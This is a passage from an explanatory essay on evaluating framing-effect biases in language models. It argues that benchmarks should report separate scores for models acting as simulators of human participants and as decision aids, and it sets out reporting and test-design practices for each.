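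The checklist also covers some of the failures described above. It recommends checking whether a required format affects the results and validating any software that extracts answers. Knipper and colleagues, for example, let models answer freely and used software to identify the chosen option by matching words and judging whether the surrounding text was positive or negative. If that software misread a model's style, the model's bias score would change even though its advice had not.

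Silicon samples need more detail about the simulated participants. Liu and colleagues, whose software reruns published studies, point out that results depend on the persona, the wording, the order of the options and the response format. Their program therefore records each participant's configuration, the model's full input, its raw output and the answer extracted from that output. With those records, another researcher could check whether an odd result came from the model, the persona or the software.

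A report could easily leave out the memory setting. By default, the program by Liu and colleagues adds each question and answer to what the simulated participant sees next, but researchers can turn this off for a particular question. If a simulated student reads the disease problem in terms of lives saved and then in terms of deaths, a model that can see its first answer may match its second answer to the first. Each student in the 1981 study saw only one version, so a small effect in this test could come from the procedure rather than the model. A role statement can include whether the model had this memory and leave the rest to the full record.

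### One score, two scores or a test of switching

A single score that rewarded both roles could hide how well a model does in each. Suppose a developer averages the rationality score of each of the six models above with a closeness score, defined as 1 minus the gap between the model's average and the human one. DeepSeek V3 gets (0.79 + 0.79)/2 = 0.79, and GPT-4o gets (0.68 + 0.90)/2 = 0.79. All six models get the same score because every gain in one role is an equal loss in the other, as with absolute errors when a model's effect is between zero and the human effect.

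Psychologists can decide whether several tests can share one score by checking how the results correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (*convergent validity*), and that the pattern of correlations should separate them from tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If models that did well as simulators also did well as aids, one number might represent both. For these six models, the two scores have a correlation of −1, so they can't be measuring a single ability. The result would differ on tasks where people follow the normative standard, or where models are more biased than people.

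A combined score can still help someone who needs one model for both jobs and knows how much each job matters. Let *w* be the weight on the decision-aid role in the invented example. Model A's combined error is 0.05*w* + 0.45(1 − *w*) = 0.45 − 0.40*w*, and model B's is 0.50*w*. A is better when *w* is above one half, and B when it is below. The benchmark's developer can't know each user's *w*, so it makes sense to publish both errors and let users combine them.

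Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures of the same concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate. A developer could therefore average scores on several framing problems within one role, but averaging across the two roles would combine scores with different targets.

Reporting a separate error for each role can also show whether a model switches between them, provided that the same model answers the same questions with each role cue. The difference between its bias effects under the two cues isn't enough. If people show an effect of 0.50 and the target for an aid is zero, a model with an effect of 0.80 as a simulator and 0.30 as an aid has the right difference but misses both targets by 0.30.

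A test of switching should also include conversations in which the role changes, like the health official's two questions about the disease problem. Suppose the model's framing effect as an aid is 0.05 in a separate conversation and 0.20 after it has simulated the public. The increase of 0.15 directly measures carry-over. A third condition with no cue would show which role the model adopts by default. This matters because few people who ask for advice will say they want a decision aid.

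This design requires at least twice as many model calls, plus human answers for the simulator score. A developer with a small budget could reasonably test one role properly and write "not tested" for the other.

### Does a purely descriptive measure need a role?

Researchers who only want to know how a model behaves could object that a measure of bias, like a thermometer, doesn't need a rule for which readings are better. Liu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between using models to learn about people and studying the behaviour of AI for its own sake. When the AI itself is the subject, a difference from people is just as informative as a match.

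The objection is right about a plain result such as "the share choosing the sure option fell by 30 points", which has no target and can be used for either purpose. But the measure stops being purely descriptive when its developers rank models by it, call a high score "resistance", or colour some results as better than human. They have then chosen a target and should state which.

A descriptive result also depends on how researchers obtained it. A model may show a framing effect of 30 points when asked to act like a participant and 5 points when asked for the best decision, and neither figure is the model's true effect independent of the prompt. The role statement for a descriptive study can list the role as "neither" and leave the target blank, but it still needs to include the cue, the formula, the spread and the refusals.

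Researchers can make descriptive results useful for both roles by publishing the answers to each version of a question as well as the difference between them. Suppose two models show a 50-point effect on the disease problem. One chooses the sure option 72% of the time under the first wording and 22% under the second, like the students in the 1981 study, while the other chooses it 100% and 50% of the time. They are equally inconsistent as advisers, but the second would simulate those students poorly because it chooses the sure option 28 points too often under both wordings.
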